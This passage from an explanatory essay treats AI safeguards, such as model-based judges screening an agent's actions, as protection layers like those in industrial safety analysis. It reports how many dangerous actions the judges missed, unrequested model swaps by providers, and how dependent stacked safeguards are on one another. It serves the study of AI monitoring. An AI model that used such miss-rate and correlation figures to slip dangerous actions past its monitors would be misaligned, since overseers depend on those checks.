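The failure rates of AI safeguards also change more often than those of valves. In Yang's tests, a judge using Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one round of testing and 38 in another. In 50 of 112 batches for a different judge, the provider supplied a model version that Yang had not requested. In 36 of these, only a field in the log showed the change. LOPA requires a site to control changes to its protection layers, but a company that rents a model may not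 be able to control changes to it.

For the same reason, AI developers have nothing comparable to the OREDA database of equipment failures. The figures from Yang and from Alotaibi and colleagues are for particular models, test cases and search methods, so another developer cannot reuse them in its own calculation.

Yang's results suggest that the degree of dependence may be more stable than the failure rates themselves. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions, the judges' miss rates changed considerably, but two judges were again worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were again worth 1.9 to 2.2. If other researchers confirm this, developers could at least use the degree of dependence to choose combinations of safeguards. Yang also advises testing the assembled stack, as do Alotaibi and colleagues, because the separate failure rates and the correlations between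 pairs aren't enough to determine how often the whole stack will fail.
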